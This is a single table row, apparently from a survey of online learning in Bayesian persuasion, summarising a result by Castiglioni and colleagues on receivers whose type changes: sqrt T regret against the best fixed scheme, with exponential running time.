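| Receivers whose type changes | Castiglioni and colleagues | Best fixed scheme in hindsight, in the proof | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the sender learns each type; exponential running time |
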